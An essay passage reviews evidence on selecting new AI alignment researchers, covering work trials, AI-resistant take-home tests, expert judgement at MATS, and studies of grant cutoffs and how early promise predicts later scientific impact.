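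A fellowship could serve as a trial for what comes next, but programmes use it only lightly in this way. According to MATS's *Summer 2026*, roughly 80% of the fellows who applied for an extension in recent cohorts were accepted. At Pivotal, about 90% were accepted in the last cohort. Even if a programme could rank its fellows perfectly, keeping the best 80% would raise the average by only about 0.35 standard deviations. More selection probably happens when employers hire fellows, since an employer can ask a mentor about a fellow's three months of work.

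### How long a prediction lasts

A trial is usually used to predict someone's work years later. Psychologists have long argued about whether such predictions weaken with time, mostly using ability tests. Hulin, Henry and Noon (1990), in *Adding a Dimension*, pooled studies that had measured people's performance several times after an initial test. In most of them, the test predicted early performance better than late performance. Validity fell by a median of 0.29 between the first measurement and the last. A fall of that size would reduce a test's validity from 0.5 to 0.21 and shrink the advantage of a cohort chosen from the top 5% of applicants from 1.0 standard deviations to about 0.4. Keil and Cortina also found declining validity in a 2001 meta-analysis.

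This affects more than signs. Hulin and colleagues found much the same pattern when they correlated early performance with later performance on the same task. A trial measures early performance, so its predictive value should also fade over time.

Some researchers doubt that the decline is general. The psychologist Phillip Ackerman disputed the earlier claims, and Reeve and Bonaccio (2011), in *On the myth and the reality of the temporal validity degradation*, questioned them for tests of general mental ability. *Commenting on the "Great Debate"* gives a reason the decline might be smaller in research. General ability matters most while a task is new, and less once practice makes the task routine. Some complex skills never become routine, so general ability should keep predicting how well people perform them. Choosing research problems is plausibly one of these skills.

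Predictions may weaken over time because people change, so that an old score no longer describes them, or because the work changes and calls for different strengths. *Changing Abilities vs. Changing Tasks* (Dahlke, Kostal and colleagues, 2018) separated these explanations using data on students who had taken cognitive tests in up to four successive years of high school and then completed four years of college. Changes in what students needed to do well weakened predictions much more than the age of the test scores, which made only a modest difference when predicting grades from any given year of college.

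This fits the Dutch results, where the textbook exam predicted third-year grades as well as it predicted first-year grades. The uncorrected correlation fell from 0.46 to 0.38, but many of the weaker students had dropped out by then. Third-year psychology students were still reading and sitting exams, whereas alignment researchers' work changes more. A fellow mostly carries out a project that a mentor helped choose, but a researcher three years later may have to decide what a whole team should work on. If Dahlke and colleagues' explanation also applies to alignment, giving someone the same coding task again after a year would add little. A trial that includes some choice of problem should stay predictive for longer, because the later job also involves choosing problems.

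### Why extended trials left Beth Barnes uncertain

Beth Barnes ran the evaluations project at the Alignment Research Center and is now at METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. In an appendix to Chan's essay, she says she has based hiring decisions on everything from a glance at a CV to an extended work trial. She was very uncertain about most of these decisions, including those that followed long trials.

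Barnes writes that candidates arrive with different skills and knowledge, but employers usually care about how fast someone will grow, which is harder to assess. Suppose one candidate starts at 60 on some scale of research skill and gains one point a month, while another starts at 40 and gains three. The second will overtake the first after ten months. In a two-week trial, however, the first looks far better, and the second improves by only one point more, which no supervisor could detect. After three months that difference is six points, which a careful mentor might notice. On this account, a short trial mostly measures where people start, so it tends to favour those who have already had good training.

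Barnes's other difficulty was that results depended on circumstances that had little to do with the candidate, including whether they worked from the office and how much energy she had put into managing them. She writes that she would ideally have tried each person in the conditions that suited them best, but she did not have the time. If such circumstances accounted for half the variation in trial results, even a perfect reading of those results would correlate at most about 0.71 with the candidates' ability. A manager may also spend more time on candidates who seem promising in the first week. Those candidates will probably improve with the extra attention, and a longer trial would then reinforce a mistaken first impression.

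Barnes had been evaluated as a junior researcher herself. During an early research internship, she spent most of the summer stuck on what she thought was an algorithmic problem but was in fact a bug she had introduced, and she concluded that she was not suited to technical research. Twice after that, a manager who could have kept working with her chose not to. She thinks some of the people she has since turned down had much better technical skills than she did at their age.

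One career can't show how often trials go wrong, and people who did badly in a trial and then left the field are unlikely to appear in an essay like Chan's. Chan considers poor performance in a long trial a stronger signal than a rejected application. He adds that even similar jobs need different skills, so someone who fails as a research engineer in one organisation may succeed in another. Barnes's account is perhaps best read as a warning about comparing candidates who had different managers, or who got different amounts of the same manager's time.

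### What AI has done to short tasks

Until recently, a good take-home task was at least evidence that the candidate could do a few hours of good work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the company's agents completed, without help, 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours in October, up from 23% in March. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed at 75% of those that involved writing inference code, which runs a trained model for its users.

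A take-home task is probably easier for an AI agent than the average task of the same length at OpenAI, because agents do best on self-contained tasks with a clear measure of success. A take-home has to be self-contained to be fair to outsiders, and it should have a clear measure of success so that it is quick to mark.

The most detailed public account of how this affects hiring is *Designing AI-resistant technical evaluations* (2026) by Tristan Hume, who leads part of Anthropic's work on performance optimisation (making AI code run faster on its chips). Hume designed a four-hour take-home test in which candidates speed up a program on a simulated chip. It resembled the job, needed no specialist knowledge, and allowed candidates to use AI. More than 1,000 people completed it, and it helped Anthropic hire most of its performance engineers. One early candidate scored far above the rest and,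 soon after being hired, found a way around a compiler bug that was blocking a launch. Several of the team's best engineers came straight from their first degree, with little on their CVs to recommend them. These are anecdotes about people Anthropic hired, and Hume gives no validity figure, but they are the kind of success supporters of work samples hope for.

By May 2025, more than half the candidates would have scored higher by giving the whole task to Claude. Claude Opus 4 then beat nearly all of them within the time limit. Hume wrote a new two-hour version that started at the point where the model began to struggle. It worked for several months, until Claude Opus 4.5 matched the best human score. He then based a test on one of the harder optimisations from his own work, but the model solved that too, probably because many engineers had run into the same problem and written about it.

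The version that worked was a set of puzzles in a tiny, very restrictive programming language, modelled on a series of computer games. In Hume's early results, scores fit well with the quality of candidates' past work. He regrets the loss of realism, but suspects that realism "may be a luxury we no longer have". In Wernimont and Campbell's terms, Anthropic replaced a sample with something closer to a sign. The puzzles predict job performance only if skill at strange programming problems carries over to ordinary ones, and samples were meant to avoid that sort of assumption.

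Models have also improved considerably since Hume wrote, and he himself wondered how long the puzzles would last. Even specialists find it difficult to check what models can do. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in METR's latest assessment, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that these capabilities are becoming harder to measure. A small fellowship that rewrites its take-home once a year is unlikely to keep up with the models.

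### Forbidding AI, allowing it, or watching for longer

Some of Hume's colleagues wanted to ban AI from the test. He resisted, partly because a ban is hard to enforce when people work at home, and partly because engineers use AI in the job. An unenforced ban also favors applicants who break it, and safety research should not select for dishonesty. A short supervised test without AI would solve the enforcement problem, and it is a reasonable choice if the aim is to find out whether applicants understand the methods they use. It would be only indirect evidence of research ability, though, since almost nobody now does experimental work without AI.

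Nanda takes the opposite approach and strongly recommends that applicants use AI, because he wants to know how well they will do as researchers with the tools they would really use. They remain responsible for the quality of the code and the writing, and he rejects write-ups that read like careless machine output. This shifts the grading towards judgement, such as whether the question was worth asking and whether the applicant doubted a result that looked too good. But Nanda wrote those instructions in August 2025. Applicants can get both the question and the doubts from a current model, so a thoughtful write-up is weaker evidence of a thoughtful applicant than it was then. Judgement is also harder to grade consistently than the speed of a program.

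Hume considered allowing AI but requiring candidates to do much better than Claude does alone. He decided against it because people spend about half of a two-hour test understanding the problem. By then the model would be well ahead, and a candidate's best strategy might be to let it work alone.

The remaining option is to observe candidates for longer. By July, longer tasks looked less safe from AI than they had when Hume reported that people with unlimited time could still beat the best models on his original test. *Import AI 466* (Clark, 2026) describes a set of long programming tasks from METR and the research group Epoch AI. Claude Opus 4.7 finished one of them in 14 hours, for $251, and METR and Epoch AI believe it would take a person between two and 17 weeks. The models still could not do the hardest tasks. A candidate who works alone for a month and submits the result may therefore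 reveal little more than one who works alone for an afternoon.

A longer trial can give someone more time to watch the candidate make decisions. A mentor who meets a fellow every week can ask why they dropped an approach, or what result would change their mind, and can see whether last week's advice had any effect. Interviewing candidates about a task they have just finished can provide some of this information in much less time, but the rest requires a mentor's continued attention. In the research phase, Nanda gives each pair an hour and a half a week. Doing the same for all 16 pairs in the two-week sprint, when he decides whom to keep, would take him 24 hours a week.

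## The case for expert judgement in a field without settled standards

Some people think selectors should rely from the start on expert judgement, like that of a mentor who questions a candidate every week, and use tests and trial tasks at most to decide whom an expert should meet. A good record shows that someone has solved problems their colleagues cared about when researchers share standards, but when they don't agree on what the problem is, it may show only skill at problems somebody else set. The scarce skill in such a field is choosing the right problem.

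Eliezer Yudkowsky holds this view in its most extreme form. He co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and by 2022 he had worked on the dangers of AI for 21 years. In MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons to expect that advanced AI will kill everyone, he writes that the field "does not have a recognition function to distinguish real progress", and that a billion dollars spent on it would therefore produce mostly noise.

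### Why acclaimed outsiders may not help

If people in alignment can't recognise good work, a funder might recruit people already recognised in another field, but Yudkowsky thinks this would fail even at $5 million a person. He has in mind people from fields with tight feedback loops, where a result soon turns out to be right or wrong. They may not do equally good work without that feedback. They also chose a field that would make their talent visible, even if humanity needed it more elsewhere. They probably lack the trait he is looking for, because nearly everyone does.

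That trait is the ability to notice a fatal difficulty without having to be persuaded of it by someone else. Yudkowsky relates it to "security mindset", the habit of asking how a system could fail, and to being able to work in a chaotic field. He admits he doesn't understand how the ability works and can't train it in others. He considers someone a peer only if they could have written his list from scratch, unprompted. He says nobody did in the roughly five years he left it unwritten.

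The trait's rarity matters even if acclaimed people are much more likely than others to have it. Yudkowsky concedes that very talented people have better odds than a random person, especially if they are in their twenties and have done the reading. Suppose one technically trained person in 1,000 has the trait, and acclaimed people are ten times as likely to have it. Only one acclaimed recruit in 100 would have it. At $5 million each, a funder would spend an average of $500 million to get one such person, and still wouldn't know which of the 100 it was.

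His doubt that excellence carries over is harder to assess. The olympiad results suggest that early excellence can carry over to original research, but they cover only mathematics, where feedback is clear.

Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, rejects much of Yudkowsky's list, but in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022) he agrees that many alignment projects make no progress on the key difficulties, partly because people gravitate to whatever is most tractable. Researchers in other fields often pick problems that are just barely out of reach, whereas alignment researchers took on theirs because it was important, and nobody has made sure that they can solve it. A career spent picking solvable problems could be poor preparation for alignment research.

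### Which problems newcomers drift towards

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher who works mainly on theory, blames selection for much of this drift. In *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024), he imagines two newcomers with similar training, Alice and Bob. Alice spends a few months on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI to report what it knows even when people can't check. She learns why the problem is hard, correctly sees that she is getting nowhere, and moves to another area. Bob works on debate, in which AI systems argue against each other so that a person can judge between them. He produces small but tangible results, so he continues and funders keep paying him. If this happens across a field, most of the people who stay will be working on easy problems, whether or not those are the ones that matter.

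Wentworth compares such researchers to the drunk who looks for his keys under a streetlight because that is where the light is. He suggests this happens because a newcomer who reaches the hard part of a problem sees no way to start, turns to something easier within seconds, and justifies the switch afterwards.

Bob would rank above Alice on most of the outcomes that a fellowship can measure early, because he has results to show and she has none. Someone who knew the problem well might see that Alice had learned more. However, Wentworth assumes that work like Bob's does little for the real problem, and says openly that he won't argue the point. One reviewer of the essay replied that much of what Wentworth calls searching under the streetlight is sensibly focusing on problems that people can solve.

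Wentworth's remedy is to recruit different people. Many newcomers have come through student clubs for effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good. He describes them as fairly standard science undergraduates from fairly standard universities, and thinks they lack the skill to see a way into the hard problems. He thinks that takes roughly the skill of a physics postdoc, though he doesn't insist on the degree and has no doctorate himself. He has tried training people, and concluded that nothing replaces years of technical study. He would also keep the physicists he wants to recruit mostly separate from the current field, in a community that rewards progress on the hard problems.

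This is in some tension with Yudkowsky's argument. Physics has established standards, so a selector who knows nothing about alignment can find out whether someone is as good as a physics postdoc. If Wentworth is right about physicists, selectors could use a demanding technical test for much of the selection, and experts would only have to choose among the people who passed, but Yudkowsky would expect most of those people to lack the trait that matters.

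### Whether only the skilled can recognise skill

The case for expert judgement can be set out as follows:

1. Progress in alignment depends on working on the right problems, and most researchers work on others.
2. Choosing the right problems takes research taste, which is rare and differs from skill at solving set problems.
3. Grades, test scores and publications mostly measure skill at set problems.
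4. Only people who have research taste can recognise it in others.
5. Therefore, people with research taste should choose the field's new researchers.

Someone could accept the first three claims and still prefer to admit people widely or by lottery, so the conclusion depends on the claim about recognition. Wentworth defends a general version of it in *When Money Is Abundant, Knowledge Is The Real Wealth*. Even if somebody knows how to turn a billion dollars into a cure for cancer, Jeff Bezos can't tell that person from the thousands who wrongly believe they know. In *On Identifying Human Capital*, Dunning (2015) reviewed psychological research on how people judge expertise and concluded that most people fail to recognise genius in others because their own expertise is flawed. Pooling many opinions can make judgements worse if too few people can identify the best idea.

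This is evidence that poor judges miss excellent people, but it doesn't show that a judge must be as good as the candidate. Christiano thinks checking work is much easier than producing it in virtually every domain. He was writing about whether people could check research done by AI, but the point also applies to human research. For example, most of the scholars who accepted Newton's account of light could not have come up with it. A judge probably needs enough taste to follow a candidate's reasoning and notice where it is shallow, and a fair number of experienced researchers may have that.

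A beginner has no finished results to check, so the judge has to infer from a conversation or a rough proposal how well they will choose problems in a few years. The economics admissions committee in Grove and Wu's study seems to have been able to do this to some extent, but it had the advantage that economists agree on which journals are best.

### How MATS delegates the choice

MATS largely puts this view into practice. Its staff are not experts in every branch of safety research, so they rely on what MATS calls a "chain of trust". Staff select advisers, advisers select mentors, and mentors select fellows, who often choose their own projects. For winter 2024–25, staff listed about 100 possible advisers, invited about 30, and found 12 who were available. The advisers rated 87 mentor applicants from 1 to 10, mostly in areas they knew, and the median applicant received four ratings. MATS generally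 accepted applicants who averaged 7 or more. It also accepted some who averaged between 5 and 7, to broaden the range of research and offset any biases the advisers might share.

Mentors look for different things in applicants. In *My experience applying to MATS 6.0*, an applicant describes interviewing with 12 mentors and receiving offers from five, both unusually high numbers. Some of the other seven may have made no offer only because they had no room, but if the applicant had interviewed with just those seven, they would have been rejected.

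According to MATS, each stream reviewed its own applicants until summer 2026. Applicants now take central tests first. For winter 2027, MATS set a 20-minute reasoning test and, for experimental research, one or two standardised assessments of technical skill and research taste. Mentors rank the remaining applicants, often after running their own interviews and work tests, and a matching process combines these rankings with the applicants' preferences.

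Experts still make the final choice, but only among applicants who have passed the tests. With more than 2,000 applicants, mentors probably need some such filter. If the strong version of the view is right, though, the filter may remove people whom only an expert would have noticed. An earlier test of research taste was not a close substitute for the mentors' judgement. *A5 — Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* reports an AUC of 0.63, where 0.5 is guessing, for using the test's scores to predict which applicants mentors would rank.

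### Who chooses the judges

Relying on expert judgement starts with staff choosing advisers in fields where the staff are not experts. If only people with taste can recognise it, this is the least reliable step. Wentworth gives an unkind example. The head of an AI company consults two prominent safety thinkers, both obviously clever. One believes that alignment is very hard and incompatible with racing to build advanced AI, while the other's views can be stretched to permit the race. The company adopts a version of the second thinker's views. A funder or fellowship that can't assess its advisers' arguments could make a similar choice without noticing. Choosing advisers is still easier than choosing beginners, because established researchers have years of public work that other people have criticised.

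If the advisers all share a mistake, their ratings alone cannot reveal it. Suppose any two advisers' ratings correlate at 0.5. If they agree only because each partly perceives true quality, the average of four ratings will correlate with quality at 0.89. If half of the variation they share comes instead from a common belief unrelated to quality, that correlation falls to 0.63. Adding advisers would bring the first correlation closer to 1, but the second could never exceed 0.71.

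One authority can lead many people to the same belief. According to a comment on *The Field of AI Alignment*, when MIRI essentially declared defeat, many people concluded that any approach resembling MIRI's was doomed. If several of them sat on a panel, they would seem to have reached the same view independently, even though it came from one source.

Christiano suggests testing judges by their predictions. If Yudkowsky's intuitions rest on 20 years of evidence, he should be able to forecast events better than people who don't share them, and Christiano offers to compete with him. Christiano also cites two forecasts he thinks Yudkowsky got wrong: that physicists were mistaken about the Higgs boson, and that real AI would probably come from a small group rather than a large industry. This test is valuable because it doesn't depend on anyone's standards for research. But someone may be good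 at forecasting and bad at choosing research problems, or the reverse.

Another check would be to follow the people the judges rejected. If their later work was as important as that of the people selected, the judges added nothing. But the judges' circle may also decide who gets jobs and which work counts as important, so the check needs an outcome the circle does not control. In experimental work, this could be whether engineers outside the field adopt a technique, or whether it still works on the next generation of models. Theoretical work has few such outcomes, and selectors depend most on judgement there.

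Yudkowsky would put more hope in large rewards for good work already completed, kept separate from payments to people who might do good work later. A funder offering these rewards would not have to predict who will succeed, but would still need someone who can recognise good work.

Naming the judges makes their judgement a little easier to check. Commenters told MATS that statistics about anonymous advisers gave outsiders almost nothing to audit. MATS answered that anonymity made ratings more honest, as in peer review, but it later named ten of the advisers for that winter, including Nanda. Outsiders now know some of the panel's members, but not how any of them voted.

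### Connectors, iterators and amplifiers

The need for expert judgement varies with the kind of researcher a programme wants. *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams* (yams, Jones and colleagues, 2024), based on 31 interviews for MATS, classifies researchers as connectors, iterators and amplifiers. Experienced researchers often fit more than one type.

| Type | What they do | How selectors can recognise them | Demand in early 2024 |
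|---|---|---|---|
| Connector | Start new research directions that link theory and experiment | Weeks of conversation with several experts | Low, except for people with a record of important ideas |
| Iterator | Run experiments quickly and learn from the results, usually within an existing direction | Finished work, speed on coding tests | High in most organisations |
| Amplifier | Manage people and projects, and communicate | Management experience | High in organisations of 10 to 30 people |

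A few interviewees thought that intelligence or coding tests would also find connectors, but most trusted extended conversation. Small organisations had little use for more connectors, because most had already formed around one connector's vision. MATS decided to favour iterators, which it considered comparatively easy to identify, train and place. This was reasonable given the jobs on offer, but it is also the pattern Wentworth complains about, in which a field fills with people whose ability is easy to see. The interviewers reply that iterators can develop research taste through experience, and often go on to do well in connector roles.

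John Teichman of MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in the last quarter of 2025. Employers still preferred iterators, but most of the technical organisations expected connectors to become more valuable within two years, as AI took over the day-to-day work of running experiments. Teichman calls research taste perhaps the most essential and elusive skill to develop. If anyone can easily run an experiment, researchers will differ mainly in which experiments they choose to run. Interviewees had already noticed something similar in programming, where senior engineers spot and correct badly designed AI code, while junior ones often accept it and someone has to rewrite it later.

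AI may come to replace taste as well, but it is further from doing so. In *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), models did worse than experienced researchers at choosing between pairs of safety research proposals.

The employers Teichman interviewed relied heavily on expert judgement. Their main hiring signal was having worked with the candidate, or a strong endorsement from a colleague they trusted. They gave little weight to ordinary academic references, since "every professor says their students are brilliant". Some employers wanted mentors to give each fellow a structured evaluation covering taste, speed, communication and independence. They also warned that three months is often too short to distinguish an independent researcher from one who works well under close supervision.

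These are impressions from 23 conversations, and MATS has not systematically checked how well its 2024 findings held up. Research leads also have some reason to believe that the skill they are known for will soon become more valuable.

### Liking the agenda, or liking the person

The reviewer who defended tractable problems described most of Wentworth's essay as a complaint that the average alignment researcher's taste differs from his own. Expert judges in general are open to this charge. If two senior researchers each consider the other's agenda useless, each will think that a newcomer who joins the other has bad taste. That may be a fair way to judge an established researcher, because choosing an agenda is a large part of the job, but a newcomer's agenda mostly reflects what they happened to read and who offered them a place.

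A careful judge can give more weight to candidates' reasoning than to their conclusions, for instance by asking them for the best objection to their own plan, or for an account of an opposing view that its supporters would accept. (Christiano doubts that Yudkowsky could give such an account.) A programme can also recruit judges who disagree with each other, so that candidates can apply to another judge if one dismisses them. Mentors who take only people interested in their own agenda may just be choosing people they can supervise well. If so, it is a mistake to read their rejections as judgements of ability.

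The other common objection is that judges favour people who resemble them. Yudkowsky's test for a peer comes close to making resemblance the standard. Christiano argues that Yudkowsky's list of difficulties reflects his particular intellectual focus. The Alignment Research Center's report on eliciting latent knowledge describes at least ten difficulties that Christiano considers as serious as Yudkowsky's twenty or so, and only about half of them overlap with Yudkowsky's. Wentworth is a theorist, and his examples of people who can make headway came from a theory conference. MATS looks for commitment to its mission, relevant experience and credible references, all of which come more easily to people who already know the field.

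A judge with good taste can be right to favour candidates who resemble them, since candidates with good taste will share that trait. But candidates may also share the judge's training, friends and vocabulary, and the judge can't easily tell which similarity is making the impression.

MATS's figures for winter 2024–25 allow a rough check on whether advisers favoured their own fields. Most advisers worked in more than one.

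| Field | Advisers working in it | Applicants to be mentors | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight and control | 6 on control, 3 on oversight | 18 | 11 (61%) |
| Evaluations | 5 | 14 | 8 (57%) |
| Governance | 5, including security | 15 | 6 (40%) |
| Agency (including agent foundations) | 3 | 15 | 6 (40%) |
| Interpretability | 6 | 24 | 7 (29%) |

Equal numbers of advisers worked on interpretability and control, but applicants in interpretability were about half as likely to get in as those in control. The interpretability applicants may have been weaker, or the advisers may have thought the field was crowded. Simple loyalty to their own fields doesn't explain the result, though advisers could still have favoured people they knew.

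Supporters of expert judgement can also point out that tests do not remove the problem, because somebody has to decide what the tests reward. In summer 2026, MATS's central score for experimental applicants gave research skills half the weight, but multiplied that part by 0.6 for people whose experience was distant from their chosen streams. That rule also favours people who resemble the current field, although MATS can at least see the multiplier and change it.

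## The case for admitting widely because early signals are weak

Tests, trial tasks and expert interviews all require selectors to recognise good researchers who haven't yet done much research. Some people doubt that anyone can do this well enough to justify turning most applicants away. Early signals are noisy, people improve at different rates, and luck plays a large part in who produces something important. On this view, programmes should admit many more people and choose among them once they have work to show.

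The example of 2,000 applicants and a test with a validity of 0.3 shows why admitting widely is attractive. The 100 applicants who would perform best count as excellent.

| Places | Excellent applicants admitted, out of 100 | Chance that the next person on the list is excellent |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 14 | 11% |
| 400 | 41 | 7% |
| 1,000 | 74 | 4% |

Because the test is weak, the first person rejected by a programme with 100 places has an 11% chance of being excellent, only slightly below the 14% average for those it accepts. If the programme instead admits 400 people and later keeps the 100 who do the best work, about 24 of those 100 will be excellent, assuming that the work has a validity of 0.5 and that its errors are unrelated to the test's. That is nearly as many as if all 2,000 applicants had done the work.

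Someone still has to judge the work, and people in alignment disagree about how. But if Christiano is right that checking work is easier than producing it, finished research should be easier to judge than an applicant's promise.

### Chan's argument and 60 first impressions

Lawrence Chan makes the argument about noise for alignment in *Evaluations (of new AI Safety researchers) can be noisy*, though he writes mostly for applicants. He had met a few people who gave up on AI safety after MATS or a similar programme rejected them, and he thinks they read too much into the rejection. Reviewers often see very little of an applicant. For example, they are expected to spend about ten minutes on each application in the first round of admissions to Berkeley's AI PhD. Research taste is especially hard to see in beginners, because almost everyone starts with poorly thought-out ideas and improves with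 practice.

The organiser of a 2015 workshop told Chan that he was probably not good enough at mathematics to contribute to AI safety, and OpenAI twice rejected him for an internship without an interview. He went on to work at Redwood Research and the Alignment Research Center. Stories like his show that selectors make mistakes, but they don't show how often this happens.

In the essay's appendix, an anonymous senior researcher listed people they had met before 2021, including 60 junior people who already wanted to work on AI safety. The researcher guessed how promising each had seemed at the time, then rated how promising each seemed now, often after looking up what they had done since. On a ten-point scale, the ratings changed by an average of 0.05, with a standard deviation of 1.37. The two people who now ranked highest had first seemed "somewhat above average" and "below average". The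 researcher concluded that they were bad at identifying great people from a single early meeting.

The average change shows only that the first impressions were neither too generous nor too harsh overall. How well they predicted the later ratings depends on how widely the ratings were spread, which the researcher did not report. If the standard deviation, *s*, was the same both times, the correlation is 1 − 1.37²/(2*s*²). That is about 0.06 if *s* was 1.0, 0.35 if it was 1.2, and 0.58 if it was 1.5. The researcher says most ratings fell between 5 and 8, which is consistent with all three values of *s*. So the same results could come from a judge with almost no ability to predict later ratings or from one who predicts better than a structured interview.

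If early signals correlate with later performance at 0.35, there is a nearly 40% chance that at least one of the eventual top two people out of 60 first seemed below average. At a correlation of 0.58, the chance is still about one in eight.

The rater also reconstructed the first ratings from memory, already knowing how these people had turned out. Hindsight probably pulled those ratings towards the later ones, and if so, notes made at the time would have predicted less well. But because all 60 people had already got a meeting with a senior researcher, first impressions might do better at separating the strongest from the weakest in a whole applicant pool.

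### How much of a scientist's impact is luck

Established sciences offer much larger samples. In *Quantifying the evolution of individual scientific impact* (2016), Sinatra, Wang and colleagues examined 2,887 physicists who had published for at least 20 years, and measured each paper's impact by its citations after ten years. A physicist's most-cited paper was equally likely to be the first, the last or any in between. Frank Wilczek won a Nobel Prize for his first paper, and John Fenn won one for work he published after Yale forced him to retire. Most physicists published their most-cited paper within about 20 years of their first, but changes in how many papers they wrote each year fully explain this.

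If the best paper can come at any point, a selector who looks only at someone's first few papers will often miss it. But physicists whose other papers did well also tended to have a more successful best paper than chance alone would explain. Sinatra and colleagues therefore modelled a paper's impact as *Q* × *p*, where *p* is the luck of the particular project, drawn from the same distribution for everyone, and *Q* is specific to the scientist and stays constant.

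On a logarithmic scale, luck had a variance of 0.93 and *Q* a variance of 0.21, so differences between scientists account for about 18% of the variation in impact between single papers (0.21 out of 1.14). The impact of one paper therefore correlates with *Q* at about 0.43. The correlation rises to 0.73 for the average of five papers and 0.90 for the average of 20.

Both sides can use this result. Selectors have little evidence about a beginner with one paper or none, which favours waiting. But *Q* was very stable. For 95% of the 823 scientists with at least 50 papers, it was the same in the first and second halves of their careers, within the range of chance. This stability counts against the view that success is mostly a matter of getting enough attempts. In the model, a scientist with a *Q* of 1.2 has to write at least 100 papers before one of them can be expected to reach 30 citations.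 With a *Q* of 10, the best of 100 papers would get about 250 citations. Giving more people a chance therefore does the most good if someone later identifies and backs those with a high *Q*.

A fellowship can't estimate *Q* the way Sinatra and colleagues did, because a fellow may leave with one paper, and its impact would take ten years to measure. It also isn't clear what *Q* is. Sinatra and colleagues say that it may partly reflect a scientist's education or institution, and *Stochastic modeling of scientific impact* (2021) argues that a model in which scientists cite papers at random and copy some of their references could also explain the pattern. The physicists had also all stayed in the profession for 20 years. If people with a low *Q* tend to leave early, *Q* matters more among beginners than these figures suggest.

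### Just above and just below the line

Grant competitions are a more direct test of whether selectors can distinguish between close candidates. *Early-career setback and future career impact* (Wang, Jones and Wang, 2019) studied junior scientists who applied to the US National Institutes of Health between 1990 and 2005 for a grant worth about $1.3 million. It compared 561 who scored just above the funding line with 623 who scored just below it. The two groups were alike on all ten characteristics measured beforehand, including earlier publications and citations.

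Among those who stayed in the system, the near-misses did better. Over the next five years, 16.1% of their papers were among the most cited 5% in their field and year, compared with 13.3% for the near-winners. The two groups published about the same number of papers per person. But a near-miss raised the chance of permanently disappearing from the system by more than ten percentage points.

The near-misses may have done better because they learned something from rejection, or only because the weaker ones left. To test the second explanation, Wang and colleagues removed near-winners until both groups had lost the same proportion of people. They removed those with the most papers and the fewest highly cited ones, which made the remaining near-winners look better, but the near-misses still did better. Even so, the benefit to a field is smaller than the headline result suggests. If the additional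 near-misses who left published nothing more, the two groups produced nearly the same number of highly cited papers per original applicant.

A larger study makes the survivorship explanation more convincing. Traag, Brady and colleagues (2025), in *The Matthew effect and early-career setbacks in research funding*, analysed 109,624 applications to six funders in Europe and Canada and found the same advantage for near-misses, but only among people who applied again. When they included everyone near the funding cutoff, funded and unfunded applicants had similar citation rates afterwards. The likely reason is that rejected applicants apply again mainly when their work is going well, whereas funded applicants apply again regardless. Removing the weakest winners can't fully correct for this, because there may be too few winners as successful as the rejected applicants who return. One *eLife* reviewer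 thought the advantage came almost entirely from one of the six funders.

Rejection therefore probably doesn't improve people. But the case for wide admission depends only on people just below the cutoff doing about as well as people just above it, and both studies are consistent with that.

Selectors rarely notice such mistakes, because the people they choose get advantages that the others don't. The sociologist Robert Merton called this the Matthew effect, after the biblical line that those who have will be given more. *The Matthew effect in science funding* (Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt, 2018) measured it among recent PhDs who applied for a Dutch grant of €250,000.

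| Later outcome | Just above the line | Just below the line |
|---|---|---|
| Applied for the main mid-career grant | 59% | 40% |
| Won that grant | 26% | 10% |
| Full professor 10 to 16 years later | 28% | 19% |

After eight years, the narrow winners had also received €180,000 more in other research funding, over twice as much as the narrow losers. But the grant did not measurably increase their publications or citations. The Dutch selectors would seem to have chosen well if judged by later grants and professorships, even though the two groups had started out almost identical.

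Part of the gap arose because the losers were less likely than the winners to apply for the mid-career grant. If the losers had applied at the same rate as the winners, and succeeded as often as the losers who did apply, about 15% of them would have won it. Chan worries about people giving up in this way. Bol and colleagues suggest telling rejected applicants how close they came, and ask whether funders should give smaller grants to more people.

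The Dutch gap may be unusually large. Traag and colleagues found that 20% of applicants just above the cutoff later won further funding, against 18% of those just below it. In *Impact of early career medical research funding*, Stavropoulou and Viney (2026) found a pattern in Britain similar to the Dutch one. An early grant raised later research income but did not improve any other academic output in the sample as a whole. Among women, it also improved citations and influence in their field.

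### Early stars and eventual ones

Highly selective programmes also admit many people who go on to publish little. In *The Research Productivity of New PhDs in Economics*, Conley and Onder (2014) followed people who completed economics PhDs in North America between 1986 and 2000. Six years after graduating, the median graduate of the top ten departments had published the equivalent of less than 0.03 of a paper in the *American Economic Review*, a leading journal. *Research Productivity of Economics PhDs* quotes them as saying that only the top 10–20% of a typical class were likely to build a record that could earn tenure at a medium-level research university. Lower-ranked departments also produced stars, though less often.

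This evidence against selection is weaker than it looks, because some graduates take jobs where nobody expects them to publish, and we can't tell from the study what the rejected applicants would have done. It still suggests that a place at a top department is a weak signal about an individual. Performance after admission is a better one, since in Athey and colleagues' study first-year grades predicted economists' jobs but the admissions ranking did not.

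The broadest evidence comes from *Recent discoveries on the acquisition of the highest levels of human performance* (Güllich, Barth and colleagues, 2025), which reviews 19 datasets covering 34,839 leading adult performers in science, music, sport and chess. The best young performers and the best adults were mostly different people. For example, 82% of athletes who competed internationally as juniors never did so as seniors, and 72% of those who competed internationally as seniors had not done so as juniors. Combining the two figures, Güllich and colleagues calculate that nearly 90% of the athletes across the two groups belonged to only one of them. The figure is about the same for the world's top ten chess players under 14 and the top ten adults.

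Even a good predictor would produce a similar number, so that figure is not by itself a case against early selection. With a validity of 0.5, which few selection methods exceed, the programme in the example accepts 24 of the 100 excellent applicants. The accepted and the excellent together make up 176 people, and 86% of them are "different people" in the sense that they belong to only one of the two groups. Güllich and colleagues point out that junior internationals had 49 times the odds of other young athletes of reaching the senior level. Most senior internationals still come from outside the junior elite because over 99% of young athletes are outside it.

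More surprisingly, they found that the 330 Nobel laureates in physics and chemistry had less citation impact early in their careers than 1,595 nominees who never won. The top three adult chess players had been weaker at 14 than those ranked fourth to tenth, although this comparison covers only 24 players. German laureates had also been less likely to get a scholarship as students than winners of the country's highest science award. The laureates had more experience of other disciplines and of work outside science.

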